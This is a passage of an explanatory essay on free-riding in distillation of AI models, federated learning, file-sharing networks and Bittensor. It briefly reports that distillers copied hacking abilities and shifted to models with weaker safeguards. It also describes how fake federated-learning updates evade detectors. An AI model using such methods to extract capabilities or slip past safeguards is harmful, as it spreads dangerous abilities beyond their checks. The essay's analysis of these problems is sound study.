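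A shorter lead makes racing less tempting because it reduces the reward for being first, but it also leaves a careful leader less time to slow down before others catch up. Anthropic adds that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It says its own research found that distillation passed on dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding, and other researchers should be able to test it.

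Developers have cooperated against distillation more readily than on other shared problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. Each loses sales to copies, so each has a private reason to help. But protection is partly a weakest-link good, because copiers can turn to whichever model is least protected. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and moved to an older Claude model and a rival's model, because it judged their safeguards weaker.

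### What AI developers give back

AI developers can argue that they give something back for what they take. They publish research and programming tools, millions of people use their chatbots for free, and some developers release models that anyone can run and modify. Many Chinese developers release models this way more than their American competitors do, so a model built partly on copied outputs can itself become a public good, though nobody can withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

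Some developers pay more directly. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were customers of Wikimedia Enterprise, its paid data service, which Google had joined in 2022. OpenAI and Google made deals with Stack Overflow in 2024. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software, it promised up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

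These contributions are real, but they rarely reach the people who did the work or paid for it. Releasing an open model doesn't fund Wikipedia's servers or give Collin a colleague. Stack Overflow's deals pay the company that owns the site, not the people who wrote the answers for free. Credits are useful to a maintainer who has time to act on what the model finds, but maintainers usually lack that time.

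### Charging without closing

The main remedies differ in whom they can keep out and in what they do to everyone else.

| Remedy | Makes the good excludable? | Cost to openness |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access to a faster service | Only the service, if the content stays free | Small |
| Blocking crawlers | Yes, for crawlers the site can recognise | Archives, researchers and small search engines may lose access too |
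| Licensing content for training | Yes, if courts enforce the owner's rights | Favours developers that can afford many deals |
| Restricting access to model outputs | Partly | More identity checks and less visible reasoning for honest customers |
| Pooled funding | No | None |

Wikimedia Enterprise charges heavy users for fast, reliable delivery of Wikipedia's content, which anyone can still copy for free. This fits Ostrom's principle that what people contribute should bear some relation to what they take. Charging works only if buying is more convenient than crawling, so the Wikimedia Foundation also has to limit the worst crawlers.

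Blocking does more harm, because a site that shuts out every crawler also shuts out the Internet Archive and university researchers, who add little to its bills. Longpre and colleagues warned that the new restrictions would affect non-commercial and academic projects as well as companies. Licences similarly put smaller developers at a disadvantage, since a newcomer may not be able to afford access to any of the large archives, while a developer worth hundreds of billions can buy access to all of them.

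Openness was already limited for model outputs, but the defences against copying still make the service worse for honest customers. Anthropic's models now summarise their reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the reasoning harder for users to check. Anthropic has also tightened checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers had opened accounts through programmes for these groups. The three US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected would then receive worse answers without knowing it. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* doubts that the United States can stop distillation.

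Software needs a different remedy, because excluding users would destroy much of its value. If a company charged for xz, somebody would soon write a free replacement. Pooled funding keeps the code open, but every company can still wait for the others to contribute, and the sums stay small. Governments can avoid this problem by funding the work through taxes, as Olson would have expected. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has paid for work on essential open software, including curl, since 2022, and companies in other countries benefit without contributing.

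## Free-riding in federated learning

Federated learning lets organisations train an AI model together while each keeps its data to itself. Participants can include hospitals, which can't publish their patients' records, and drug companies, which won't publish most of their test results, even though this data would be useful for training. All participants normally receive the finished model, so each can gain by leaving the others to contribute. Because no participant sees another's data, it is hard to tell who has contributed.

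### How several parties train one model

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the method at Google for phones, which hold messages and photos that are often too private to collect. A central server sends the current model to the participants, or clients. Each client trains it on its own data and sends back the changed parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does. The server averages these into a new model and starts another round. Clients with more examples count for more in the average:

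$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ stands for the parameters that client *k* sends back, $n_k$ for the number of examples it holds and *n* for the total across all *K* clients. Since the data stay with the clients, the server may have to rely on each client to report its own $n_k$ truthfully.

The simplest free-rider does no training and returns the model unchanged. Suppose five clients claim equal numbers of examples, and one of the model's parameters is 10. Four honest clients train the model and return 12 for that parameter, while the free-rider returns 10. The average is 11.6, and the free-rider receives the improved model too.

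The free-rider slows training but doesn't change the result it approaches. Suppose the honest clients' training moves the model towards a value of 20, covering a fifth of the remaining distance each round. Averaging in the free-rider's update reduces this to 16%, so the model needs about 28% more rounds to get equally close to 20. If nine clients in ten were free-riders, it would need about 11 times as many rounds as with none. Unlike saboteurs, free-riders want a good model, so they have no reason to push it in a wrong direction.

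### Disguises and detectors

A server can catch this free-rider by checking whether the parameters have changed. In *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, Lin, Du and Liu (2019) tested more convincing fake updates in a simulation of 100 clients training a small network, with about 200,000 parameters, to recognise handwritten digits.

A free-rider can send random numbers as a fake update. A better fake repeats the model's overall change from the previous round, which the free-rider can calculate from the difference between the last two models it received. In the example, the parameter rose from 10 to 11.6, so the free-rider adds another 1.6 and returns 13.2. The honest clients, who trained the model, return 13.28. Several free-riders using this method would all send the same update, so a careful one also adds random noise.

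The detectors look for updates that differ from the rest. A common kind, the autoencoder, compresses each update and tries to reconstruct it, because unusual updates should be harder to reconstruct. In one test, it reconstructed the free-rider's random numbers better than any honest client's update, probably because those numbers varied so little. Lin and colleagues did better with a detector that also measures how much the numbers in an update vary. When only one of the 100 clients was a free-rider, this detector identified it, even when the free-rider copied the previous round and added noise. With 20 such free-riders, no cut-off separated all of them from the honest clients.

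Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, studied how free-riders affect the model. They simulated five honest clients with one, five or 45 free-riders, using handwritten digits, small photographs and the works of Shakespeare as training data. The free-riders returned the model either unchanged or with a little noise that shrank over time. The final accuracy was similar in every case. Training slowed only slightly when half of the clients were free-riders, but when 90% were, it was still far from finished after a reasonable number of rounds. Accuracy was still similar because the honest clients alone would have reached that level early in training.

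Fraboni and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model trained with free-riders converges on average to the one the honest clients would have produced alone. A good final model is therefore no evidence that everyone contributed. Random variation around the honest clients' model is smaller if the free-riders claim to have fewer training examples. A free-rider who wants an accurate model therefore benefits from claiming a small dataset, which may also attract less attention.

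Privacy protections can make free-riders harder or easier to detect. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the combined update, so it can't check individual updates for anything unusual. But Lin and colleagues found that another protection, having clients join only some of the rounds, made copying easier to detect. A free-rider that had missed several rounds copied all the changes made since it last took part, and these were much larger than one client's normal update. The detector then found all 20 free-riders.

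*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, a more recent paper from 2026, reports similar limits. Its free-rider does train, but on a tiny dataset that it duplicates until it looks average in size. With one such free-rider among five clients, the detector was accurate only from the middle of training onwards. By then the free-rider would already have received many versions of the model.

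*Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) tests a scheme that pays clients for useful updates. The scheme's more private version pays the same amount for every update that passes a fixed quality threshold. Late in training, random noise regularly passed the threshold and earned as much as honest updates. The less private version scored each update and paid little or nothing for noise.

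All of these detection results come from simulations in which researchers programmed the free-riders. The results show that particular fake contributions can succeed or fail, but not how often anyone tries them.

### Contributing too little

A client can free-ride without faking its updates by withholding some of its data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes free-riders who have no data from those who have data and withhold it. For example, a hospital that trains on only a tenth of its records still sends a genuine update, and the server can't observe the records it withheld.

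Suppose five parties pool their examples, and a model trained on *M* examples is worth 1 − 1/*M* to each of them. Each example costs its supplier 0.0001 to collect. One more example raises the model's value to each party by about 1/*M*², so a party that considers only its own gain stops when

$$\frac{1}{M^2} = 0.0001, \quad\text{that is,}\quad M = 100$$

All five parties benefit from each example, so together they would do best to keep contributing until 5/*M*² = 0.0001, when *M* is about 224. As in the basic public goods game, each party ignores what its contribution is worth to the others.

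A party working alone would also have collected 100 examples. Pooling therefore saves the parties money, but their model is no better than the one each could have made by itself.

The result is more lopsided if one party can collect data more cheaply. If its cost per example falls to 0.00005, it wants a total of 141 examples. Another example would then be worth only 0.00005 to each of the others but cost them 0.0001, so they supply none. The efficient party ends with a payoff of about 0.986, while the four that contribute nothing get 0.993 each. This resembles what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small, except that the exploited party is the most efficient one.

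In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) prove more generally that if everyone receives a model trained on all the data, only the party with the lowest data-collection cost contributes, and it collects as much as it would have alone. Pooling therefore doesn't help with problems that are too expensive for any one party to solve alone.

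Suppose the model is worth 1 − 3,000/*M*, so it is worth nothing until the pool passes 3,000 examples, and the party with the lowest costs still pays 0.0001 per example. If that party collected data alone, its best choice would be about 5,480 examples, which would cost 0.55 for a model worth 0.45, so it collects none. If the others' costs are even slightly higher, they won't collect any either. Yet if five parties split the cost of about 12,250 examples equally, each would pay roughly 0.25 for a model worth 0.76.

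### Better models for those who contribute more

Karimireddy and colleagues propose to limit each party's benefit according to how much data it contributes, a rule they call accuracy shaping. A party that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. For each further example, the server improves the party's model by an amount worth slightly more to the party than the example cost to collect, until the party receives the full model. The server can make a model less accurate by training it on less data or adding noise to it.

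In the five-party case, a party gets no benefit from the others' data for the first 100 examples it supplies. A party that supplied 150 would receive a model worth 0.995, although the pooled data could produce one worth 0.999. Each party does best by supplying about 189 examples, which earns it the full model. The threat of a worse model is enough to make parties contribute this much, so the server never has to deliver one.

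| Arrangement | Total examples | Each party's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each party works alone | 100 each, not pooled | 0.980 |
| Everyone gets the full model, and the parties split the cost equally | 100 | 0.988 |
| The total that serves the parties best | 224 | 0.991 |
| Accuracy shaping | 947 | 0.980 |

The rule ends free-riding but leaves the parties no better off than if they had worked alone. It is designed to collect as much data as possible, so it uses up the whole gain from cooperation on collecting more data points. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that the gain goes to the people who use the model. They give the example of a law that makes self-driving car companies share data, since better models could save lives. With these numbers, the last data point is worth collecting only if its total benefit to everyone is about 90 times its benefit to one party. That is plausible for road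 safety but not for a model that only the five parties will use.

The parties would do better under a milder threat. The server could give the full model to any party that supplied 45 examples and leave each of the others with a model trained only on its own data. If the other four complied, a party would get 0.991 by complying too and at most 0.980 by refusing.

Accuracy shaping is guaranteed to collect the most data only if the server knows or can check what each party pays to collect data, follows its own rule, and can tell real data from fake. Every example must also be equally useful, which is rarely true when hospitals have different patients. The proof does not account for privacy, since it assumes that the parties send their data to the server. Ordinary federated averaging would need a further change because it sends clients the current shared model during training.

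If the server can't check costs, a party that collects data cheaply can claim that its data are expensive and supply less. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the server must then give high-cost parties a worse model than the data allow, so that low-cost parties don't benefit from posing as high-cost ones. The pool of data may also end up smaller, and low-cost parties may keep part of the gain. Karimireddy and colleagues support these results with proofs and numerical simulations but didn't test whether real organisations respond this way.

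### Paying each party for what it adds

Another approach is to measure how much each party improved the model and pay it accordingly. Many proposals use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, and record how much the model improves when party *i* joins. The Shapley value is the average of that improvement over every possible order of joining:

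$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* parties, *S* is a group that doesn't include *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the value of a model trained on that group's data. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists the properties that make this division attractive. The payments add up to the total value, parties that contribute equally get equal pay, a party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and the payments stay consistent when several games are combined into one.

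Suppose hospitals A and B can each train a model worth 60 alone, and together they can train one worth 80. The first to join adds 60 and the second adds 20, so each hospital has a Shapley value of 40.

The computation required grows quickly with the number of clients. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) notes that an exact answer requires repeating the whole training process for every possible group of clients. Ten clients form 1,023 groups, and 20 form more than a million. *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (2025) uses the exact calculation on the grounds that federations of organisations usually have few members. Larger federations can estimate the answer by recombining updates stored on the server, but the server then needs to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

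Approximations can also lose the fairness that made the Shapley value attractive. In one version that *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes, a client gets no credit for rounds in which the server didn't select it. Two clients with identical data can therefore receive different amounts of credit.

Parties can manipulate even an exact calculation. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) warns that they may inflate their data or join as several participants. Suppose hospital A registers twice with the same data. The second account adds nothing to the model, but it gets the credit in joining orders where it comes before the first. A's two accounts get 23.3 each, or 46.7 together, and B's pay falls from 40 to 33.3. With enough accounts, A's total approaches 60. Checking identities prevents this, and is easier among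 hospitals than among anonymous strangers.

Unlike accuracy shaping, the Shapley value divides the value of data that parties have already supplied. Karimireddy and colleagues object that its guarantees assume the parties were willing to supply that data. A party's fair share may still be too small to make it collect more. However, the Shapley value doesn't require anyone to know the parties' costs, and it can handle data of unequal usefulness. A consortium could reasonably use it to divide a licence fee, but if it needs members to gather new data, it should also check that the payments cover their costs.

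*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) proposes paying participants by a score for their own contribution instead of rewarding everyone for the shared model's accuracy. In the paper's model, this means free-riding is no longer an equilibrium, but nobody takes part if contributing is too burdensome.

### Drug companies and hospitals

Ten drug companies trained models together from 2019 to 2022 in the MELLODDY project. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, they used more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements of over 21 million compounds. All ten got better models, but the gains were modest. The improvements closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score on one kind of prediction and 2% on the other.

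The benefits seem to have been uneven. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, says in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), while companies that put in a little got more. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that anyone held data back. Under the formula 1 − 1/*M*, a company with 100 examples gains 81 times as much as one with 900, even if both pool all their data. But a large company that expects to gain so little has less reason to join, or to bring its best data.

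Later projects try to prevent the imbalance by choosing their members. Eli Lilly's TuneLab lets other companies use some of its models if they allow Lilly to train the models on their data. TuneLab interviews applicants about the quality of their science, and had accepted about 50 of more than 600 when Amsen reported on it. Interviews can keep out companies with nothing to offer, but they don't guarantee that those admitted will contribute all their useful data.

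In medicine, there is little evidence from working federations. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) cites a review of 612 healthcare studies, of which only 5.2% involved real clinical use. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* found that six of 68 studies trained across real, separate sites. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* found a higher share, with nine of 22 studies using real data from several sites.

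A study that uses data from several hospitals may still not be a real test of federated learning, because researchers often gather the data in one place and simulate the separation. Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, want every study to state which of six levels of authenticity it has reached. They count federation as real only when institutions keep their own data throughout training. A simulated study can test a free-rider detector, but it can't show whether a hospital would withhold records.

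Peltonen and Chomutare helped run a real network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries for three years. The main obstacles they describe are coordination, trust and differing interpretations of privacy law, rather than fake updates. Configuring firewalls alone took weeks. They also warn that partners' computing resources may range from a single graphics processor to large clusters, so a partner may contribute little because it lacks computing power.

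They therefore propose tiers of membership, in which some partners take on the full range of work and others supply a particular dataset or skill. A rule that gave worse models to every small contributor would punish the poorest hospitals along with the free-riders. Tiers avoid this if the partners agree in advance what each will provide, though someone still has to check that they provide it.

Some drug companies are also paying for new data that anyone can use. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that this might be better than more complex federated learning. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium that will publish data on how proteins interact with small molecules. Publishing the data removes the need to detect fake updates or measure each party's effect on a model, but companies that pay nothing can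 use the data too.

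## Free-riding in file-sharing networks and in Bittensor

Anyone can join a file-sharing network without giving a name, whereas hospitals that train a model together know who their partners are and can sign contracts with them. Users of a file-sharing network can also replace the program on their own computer with one that favours them. Bittensor, a network that pays people in cryptocurrency for AI work, is open in much the same way. A rule against free-riding in an open network has to make contributing worthwhile even for people willing to rewrite their own software.

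### Gnutella, where sharing earned nothing

Gnutella, released in 2000, let people download files from each other's computers without a central server. Each computer passed searches on to its neighbours, and any computer with a matching file answered. Users who offered no files could search and download just as well as those who offered thousands.

Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, recorded the network's traffic for 24 hours and counted the files offered by 33,335 computers. About 66% offered none, and a small minority supplied nearly all the files. They raised the 66% estimate to almost 70% because connection problems made some other users' files unreachable.

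| Computers offering the most files | Share of all files |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37% |
| Top 5% | 70% |
| Top 10% | 87% |
| Top 20% | 98% |

Many people who did offer files had nothing that others wanted. Of the computers that offered files, 63% never answered a search, while the top 1% gave 47% of all answers. Offering more files hardly made a computer more useful. The busiest one answered 3,436 searches with only 695 files.

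These figures show what people offered but not what they downloaded, because Gnutella hid who had requested a file. Some of the people who offered nothing may also have downloaded very little.

Adar and Huberman warned that the network could collapse. They also pointed out that it was less safe than its users believed, because the record industry only needed to sue the few who supplied most of the music. Users had assumed they were safe because the industry could not sue all of them.

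*Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine, 2005) updated the measurements and concluded that free-riding was increasingly harming the network's performance. But another team found around the same time that free-riding on Gnutella had fallen considerably. The network more than tripled in size in 11 months, to about 1.3 million computers in February 2005.

*The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* presents a model in which such networks work well despite a good deal of free-riding, which offers a theoretical reason why they survive. If everyone downloads but only a third of users upload, the average download is a third as fast as it would be if everyone uploaded at the same rate. People may still prefer a slow free download to none. A minority may also keep uploading without any reward, because uploading is little burden when their connection is otherwise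 idle.

### BitTorrent's rule

With an ordinary download, the computer that hosts the file pays for all the uploading. Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, describes a system that moves this cost to the people downloading the file, by having them upload pieces of it to each other. The program on each computer follows these steps:

1. It gets a list of other computers, called peers, that are downloading the same file, and connects to some of them.
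2. It uploads to the few peers that are currently sending it data fastest, usually four, and refuses the rest.
3. It compares the peers again every ten seconds or so, and drops any that have fallen behind.
4. At every third comparison it picks one more peer at random and uploads to that one too. This gives newcomers a first piece to trade and may turn up a better partner.

A peer that already has the whole file, called a seed, needs nothing from anyone. It uploads to the peers that can download fastest.

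The program detects free-riding within seconds, because each peer can measure what it is receiving. A peer also loses nothing by cutting off a free-rider, since it gives the place to a better partner, whereas participants in the punishment experiments had to pay to punish.

### Two programs that beat the rule

In *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, Locher, Moore and colleagues describe BitThief, a program they built that never uploads real data. It could still download whole files at high speeds, even when no seed was present.

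Such a program can exploit the random choice in step 4. Suppose each peer picks its random partner from about 50 connections and sends it 20 kilobytes a second. At any moment, a client with 50 connections will on average be the random partner of one peer. A client with 500 connections will average ten, which gives it 200 kilobytes a second without uploading anything. Each peer soon drops it, but by then others have picked it, so the threat of being dropped does little to deter a client that can easily find hundreds of peers.

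*Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, by Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, presents BitTyrant, a client that uploads only as much as it has to. The University of Washington's *Bittyrant* lecture notes explain that a standard peer divides its upload capacity equally among the peers it serves. Suppose a peer sends 20 kilobytes a second to each of the four clients that upload to it fastest, and those clients send it 15, 12, 10 and 6. A newcomer that sends 7 takes fourth place and receives 20, the same as the client that sends 15. BitTyrant tries to find the lowest rate that keeps each partner uploading to it, then uses the spare capacity to upload to more partners.

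On a 1-megabit connection, BitTyrant improved performance by a median of 70%. But average performance could fall if everyone used such a program. BitTorrent works as well as it does partly because fast peers upload more than they need to, and BitTyrant lets its user benefit from these extra uploads while uploading as little as possible.

*BitTorrent is an Auction*, by Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, argues that each peer holds an auction in which the highest bidders all win the same prize, and that people have mistaken this rule for tit-for-tat, in which each side returns what it received. Bidders in such an auction have no reason to bid more than it takes to win. Levin and colleagues propose that each peer instead divide its capacity in proportion to what it receives. In the example, the client that sends 15 would then get about twice as much as the one that sends 7.

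### Private communities and the upload ratio

BitTorrent's rule also gives nobody a reason to keep uploading once their own download has finished. Some private communities solve this with a central server that records how much each member has uploaded and downloaded across all files. They restrict or expel members whose ratio of uploads to downloads falls too low. Members can therefore seed an old file today and use the credit to download a new one next month. Like the opt-in laboratory groups with sanctions, these communities can exclude outsiders from the benefit.

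A minimum ratio can penalise members who can't find anyone to upload to, as well as those who refuse to upload. Every byte that one member downloads is a byte that another uploads, so a community's overall ratio is always 1. Suppose 100 members each download 10 gigabytes, and one of them has a fast server that supplies 600 of the 1,000 gigabytes. The other 99 can upload only 400 between them, which gives them an average ratio of about 0.4. If the minimum is 0.5, many of them will fall short even if they leave their computers on all day, because there isn't enough demand for their uploads.

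Members can also cheat, because the server relies on each member's own program to report its totals. An altered program can claim uploads that never happened. Locher and colleagues concluded that sharing communities "provide many incentives to cheat". Cheating on upload rules predates the web. Adar and Huberman recall that some dial-up bulletin boards made users upload a file before downloading one, and users met the requirement with their own bad artwork or files of random text.

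*Sharing Incentives for Lazy Free-Riders in BitTorrent and the BarterCast Reputation System* (Ganga, 2010) examines a way to track peers' contributions without a central server. In BarterCast, peers tell each other how much they have sent and received, and each peer works out for itself which others deserve its help. This removes the need for a trusted record-keeper, but peers still have to decide which reports to believe.

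Adar and Huberman had suggested another remedy, a market in which people pay for files or computing power. Declan McCullagh pointed out on his mailing list in August 2000 that a service called MojoNation was already trying it. Payment gives people a reason to help a stranger who has nothing else they want. Bittensor applies the idea to AI.

### How Bittensor pays for AI work

In *Incentivizing Intelligence*, Hu, Dawn and Shaabana originally proposed that AI systems rank each other over the internet and that the network reward the highest ranked. In the present network, some participants do the work and others rank it. The network consists of subnets, each specialising in one task, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), there were 128 subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants in each. Their pay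 comes from newly issued TAO, the network's currency, then worth about $345 per token.

In each subnet, the process works as follows:

1. Participants called miners do the task.
2. Participants called validators test the miners' work and give each miner a score. A validator's scores add up to 1.
3. About every 72 minutes, the network combines the scores. For each miner it finds the highest score that validators with more than half of the stake support, and ignores anything a validator gave above that level.
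4. The network divides the new tokens, with 41% going to the miners, 41% to the validators and 18% to the subnet's owner.

A validator's stake is the tokens it has locked up as a deposit, plus any that other people lock up to back it in return for a share of its pay. Validators with more stake have more influence over the scores and earn more. Capping the highest scores prevents a validator with little stake from inflating a friend's pay, but it does not stop a group that holds most of the stake, because that group sets the cap.

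Miners have a reason to fake their work with as little effort as they can, like clients that send fake training updates in federated learning. The network depends on validators to catch them by running their own tests, which take computing power and skilled work.

### Why copying scores pays

Everyone can see the scores. Bittensor's developers argue in their documentation that this is necessary so that people can check that the payments are fair. But public scores also let a validator skip the tests and submit a copy of the latest consensus.

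The developers give the payment formulas in *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024). The network actually averages a validator's rewards over several rounds. Without that averaging, validator *j*'s share of the validators' pay simplifies to

$$D_j = \frac{S_j T_j}{\sum_k S_k T_k}, \qquad T_j = \sum_i \min(w_{ji}, \bar w_i)$$

Here $S_j$ is the validator's stake, $w_{ji}$ is the score it gives miner *i*, and $\bar w_i$ is the consensus score for that miner. $T_j$ measures how closely the validator agrees with the consensus, and reaches its maximum of 1 when none of the validator's scores are cut off. The formula contains no term for whether the validator tested anything.

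Suppose three honest validators and a copier have equal stakes and score two equally good miners, X and Y. Testing is imprecise, so the honest validators' scores differ a little. The copier submits last round's consensus. The validators share 100 tokens, and testing costs each honest validator the equivalent of 5 tokens.

| Validator | Scores for X and Y | Scores that count | Pay | Pay after testing costs |
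|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4 | 23.7 | 18.7 |
| Honest 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 26.3 | 21.3 |
| Honest 3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 | 23.7 | 18.7 |
| Copier | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 26.3 | 26.3 |

The copier is paid about 7% more than the average honest validator, because the consensus averages out individual validators' errors. Copying would therefore be more profitable than honest validation even if testing were free.

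Now suppose that three of the four validators copy and X becomes much better than Y. The honest validator scores X at 0.8 and Y at 0.2, while the copiers still give both 0.5. The network cuts its 0.8 to 0.5, so the honest validator earns 18.9 tokens, from which it must pay for its tests, while each copier earns 27.0. Once copiers hold most of the stake, honest work loses money and good new miners are unlikely to be recognised.

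### Hiding the scores

The Opentensor Foundation, one of the organisations behind Bittensor, analysed the problem in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024). The foundation has an interest in reassuring token holders, because the tokens' value depends on confidence in the network. But the paper's results were not especially flattering, which makes them easier to believe.

The foundation points out that the network can't simply punish validators whose scores look alike, because two honest validators should often agree, and one with a slow connection may always appear to follow the others. Its remedy is to hide the scores until they are out of date. A validator first publishes a scrambled version of its scores and later publishes the key. The validator includes a random number with the scores before scrambling them, because a copier could otherwise recognise a set of scores that it had seen before.

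In the example, suppose the other three validators are honest again and all give the improved miner X a score of 0.8, while the copier can see only the old scores of 0.5 and 0.5. The copier then earns 18.9, which is less than the 22.0 each honest validator has left from its 27.0 after testing costs. But if X's true score has risen only to 0.6, the copier earns 23.1 and each honest validator 20.6 after costs. With these numbers, copying earns more than honest testing until X's score has moved by about 0.19.

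The foundation tested the remedy on records from 30 subnets over about two days in May 2024. It added an imaginary validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest public consensus. It then compared this copier's earnings per token of stake with those of the median validator.

| Copier's earnings, relative to the median | What follows |
|---|---|
| Above 100% | People move their stake from honest validators to the copier |
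| 82% to 100% | People withdraw their stake from the copier, but copying still pays more than placing its own stake behind an honest validator |
| Below 82% | The copier does better by placing its stake behind an honest validator |

The 82% figure comes from the 18% fee that validators normally charge the people who back them. Hiding the scores pushed the copier below 100% in 20 subnets, but never below 82%. In the other ten, the copier always did at least as well as the median validator, even when the scores stayed hidden for nearly 23 hours.

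The comparison also overstates how well the remedy works, because it leaves out what honest validators spend on testing. A copier that earns 95% as much as an honest validator still makes more profit if testing costs more than 5% of the honest validator's pay. Hiding the scores for longer also delays the recognition of good new miners. In most subnets where the remedy worked, nearly all of the effect had appeared after six hours.

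A second remedy, called liquid alpha, changes how quickly a validator's pay responds to new scores. Pay responds faster for miners with high scores, so validators that notice a rising miner early earn more than those that follow later. *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* reports a simulation in which a miner's score jumped by 0.5 and liquid alpha reduced the copier's pay by about a quarter five rounds later. When the score rose by only 0.1, the reduction was 6%, and from the eighth round onwards liquid alpha helped the copier.

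The paper lists eight subnets where liquid alpha shortened the hiding time needed to make copying less profitable than honest work, in two cases from 15 rounds to 7. It leaves out the subnets where neither remedy was enough. The results also depend heavily on which days the researchers chose. For one subnet, the first paper found no hiding time that worked, but the second, with about a day more data, found that five rounds were enough even without liquid alpha.

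Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* reports that a new version of score hiding launched in December 2024, and that each subnet's owner controls its settings. TrustedStake, a company that spreads its customers' stake among validators, later said that copiers had only a "negligible" advantage in yield over other validators, according to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. The company makes its money from the network. Even if it is right, a copier that earns the same yield as an honest validator still saves the cost of testing.

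Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, states that hiding scores makes copying impossible, but later concedes that "nothing can prevent weight copying" where the ranking of miners hardly changes. It advises subnet owners to design tasks in which miners have to keep improving, and suggests a newer version of liquid alpha for subnets where scores change only about once a week. Owners have some reason to follow this advice, since a subnet with poor scores should eventually lose its value. But customers might also want an established task with a stable set of good miners, which is where copying is safest.

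### What outsiders have measured

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed daily records for all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. They work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they are not neutral either, but they used public data. They calculated the correlation of pay with stake and with the network's own measures of performance. A correlation of 1 would mean pay rose exactly in line with the other quantity.

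| | Stake and pay | Performance measure and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth much more than quality. Validators' pay depends on their stake by design. The miners' figure is more surprising, because a miner's own stake isn't in the formula for its pay. This may be partly because successful miners keep their earnings as stake, in which case high pay leads to high stake and not the reverse.

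The performance measures are a bigger problem, because a validator's score measures its agreement with other validators, so a perfect copier would look like an excellent validator. Paying validators more for high scores, as Lui and Sun suggest, could therefore make copying more attractive. Their data can't show how good the miners' work was or how many validators were copying.

Lui and Sun also found that in the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts held a majority, which is enough to control the consensus. Lui and Sun recommend capping the stake that counts for each account at the 88th percentile. In their simulations, this raised the share of accounts needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But an anonymous network cannot easily stop a rich holder from avoiding the cap by splitting tokens among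 many accounts, much as a hospital could register twice to increase its share under the Shapley value.

Their data end the day before a large upgrade in February 2025 that changed how the network divides tokens among subnets, so the figures may not describe the network in 2026.

### Bittensor in 2026

In December 2025 the network halved the number of new tokens it distributes each day from 7,200 to 3,600. At the March 2026 price, 3,600 tokens were worth about $1.2 million. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that a subnet's income now depends on how much money investors put into it minus how much they take out. A subnet receives nothing if investors are taking out more than they put in.

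This gives investors a reason to look for subnets that do useful work. But they may also buy because of publicity or because they expect others to buy. Mark Basa, a believer in the network who runs a dashboard that tracks the subnets, told MPost in *Decentralized AI In Action* that some subnets "have received millions in emissions and built very little". He also pointed to subnets with real customers, such as Chutes, which runs AI models for 400,000 users. Paying customers provide a test of quality that doesn't depend on the validators' scores.

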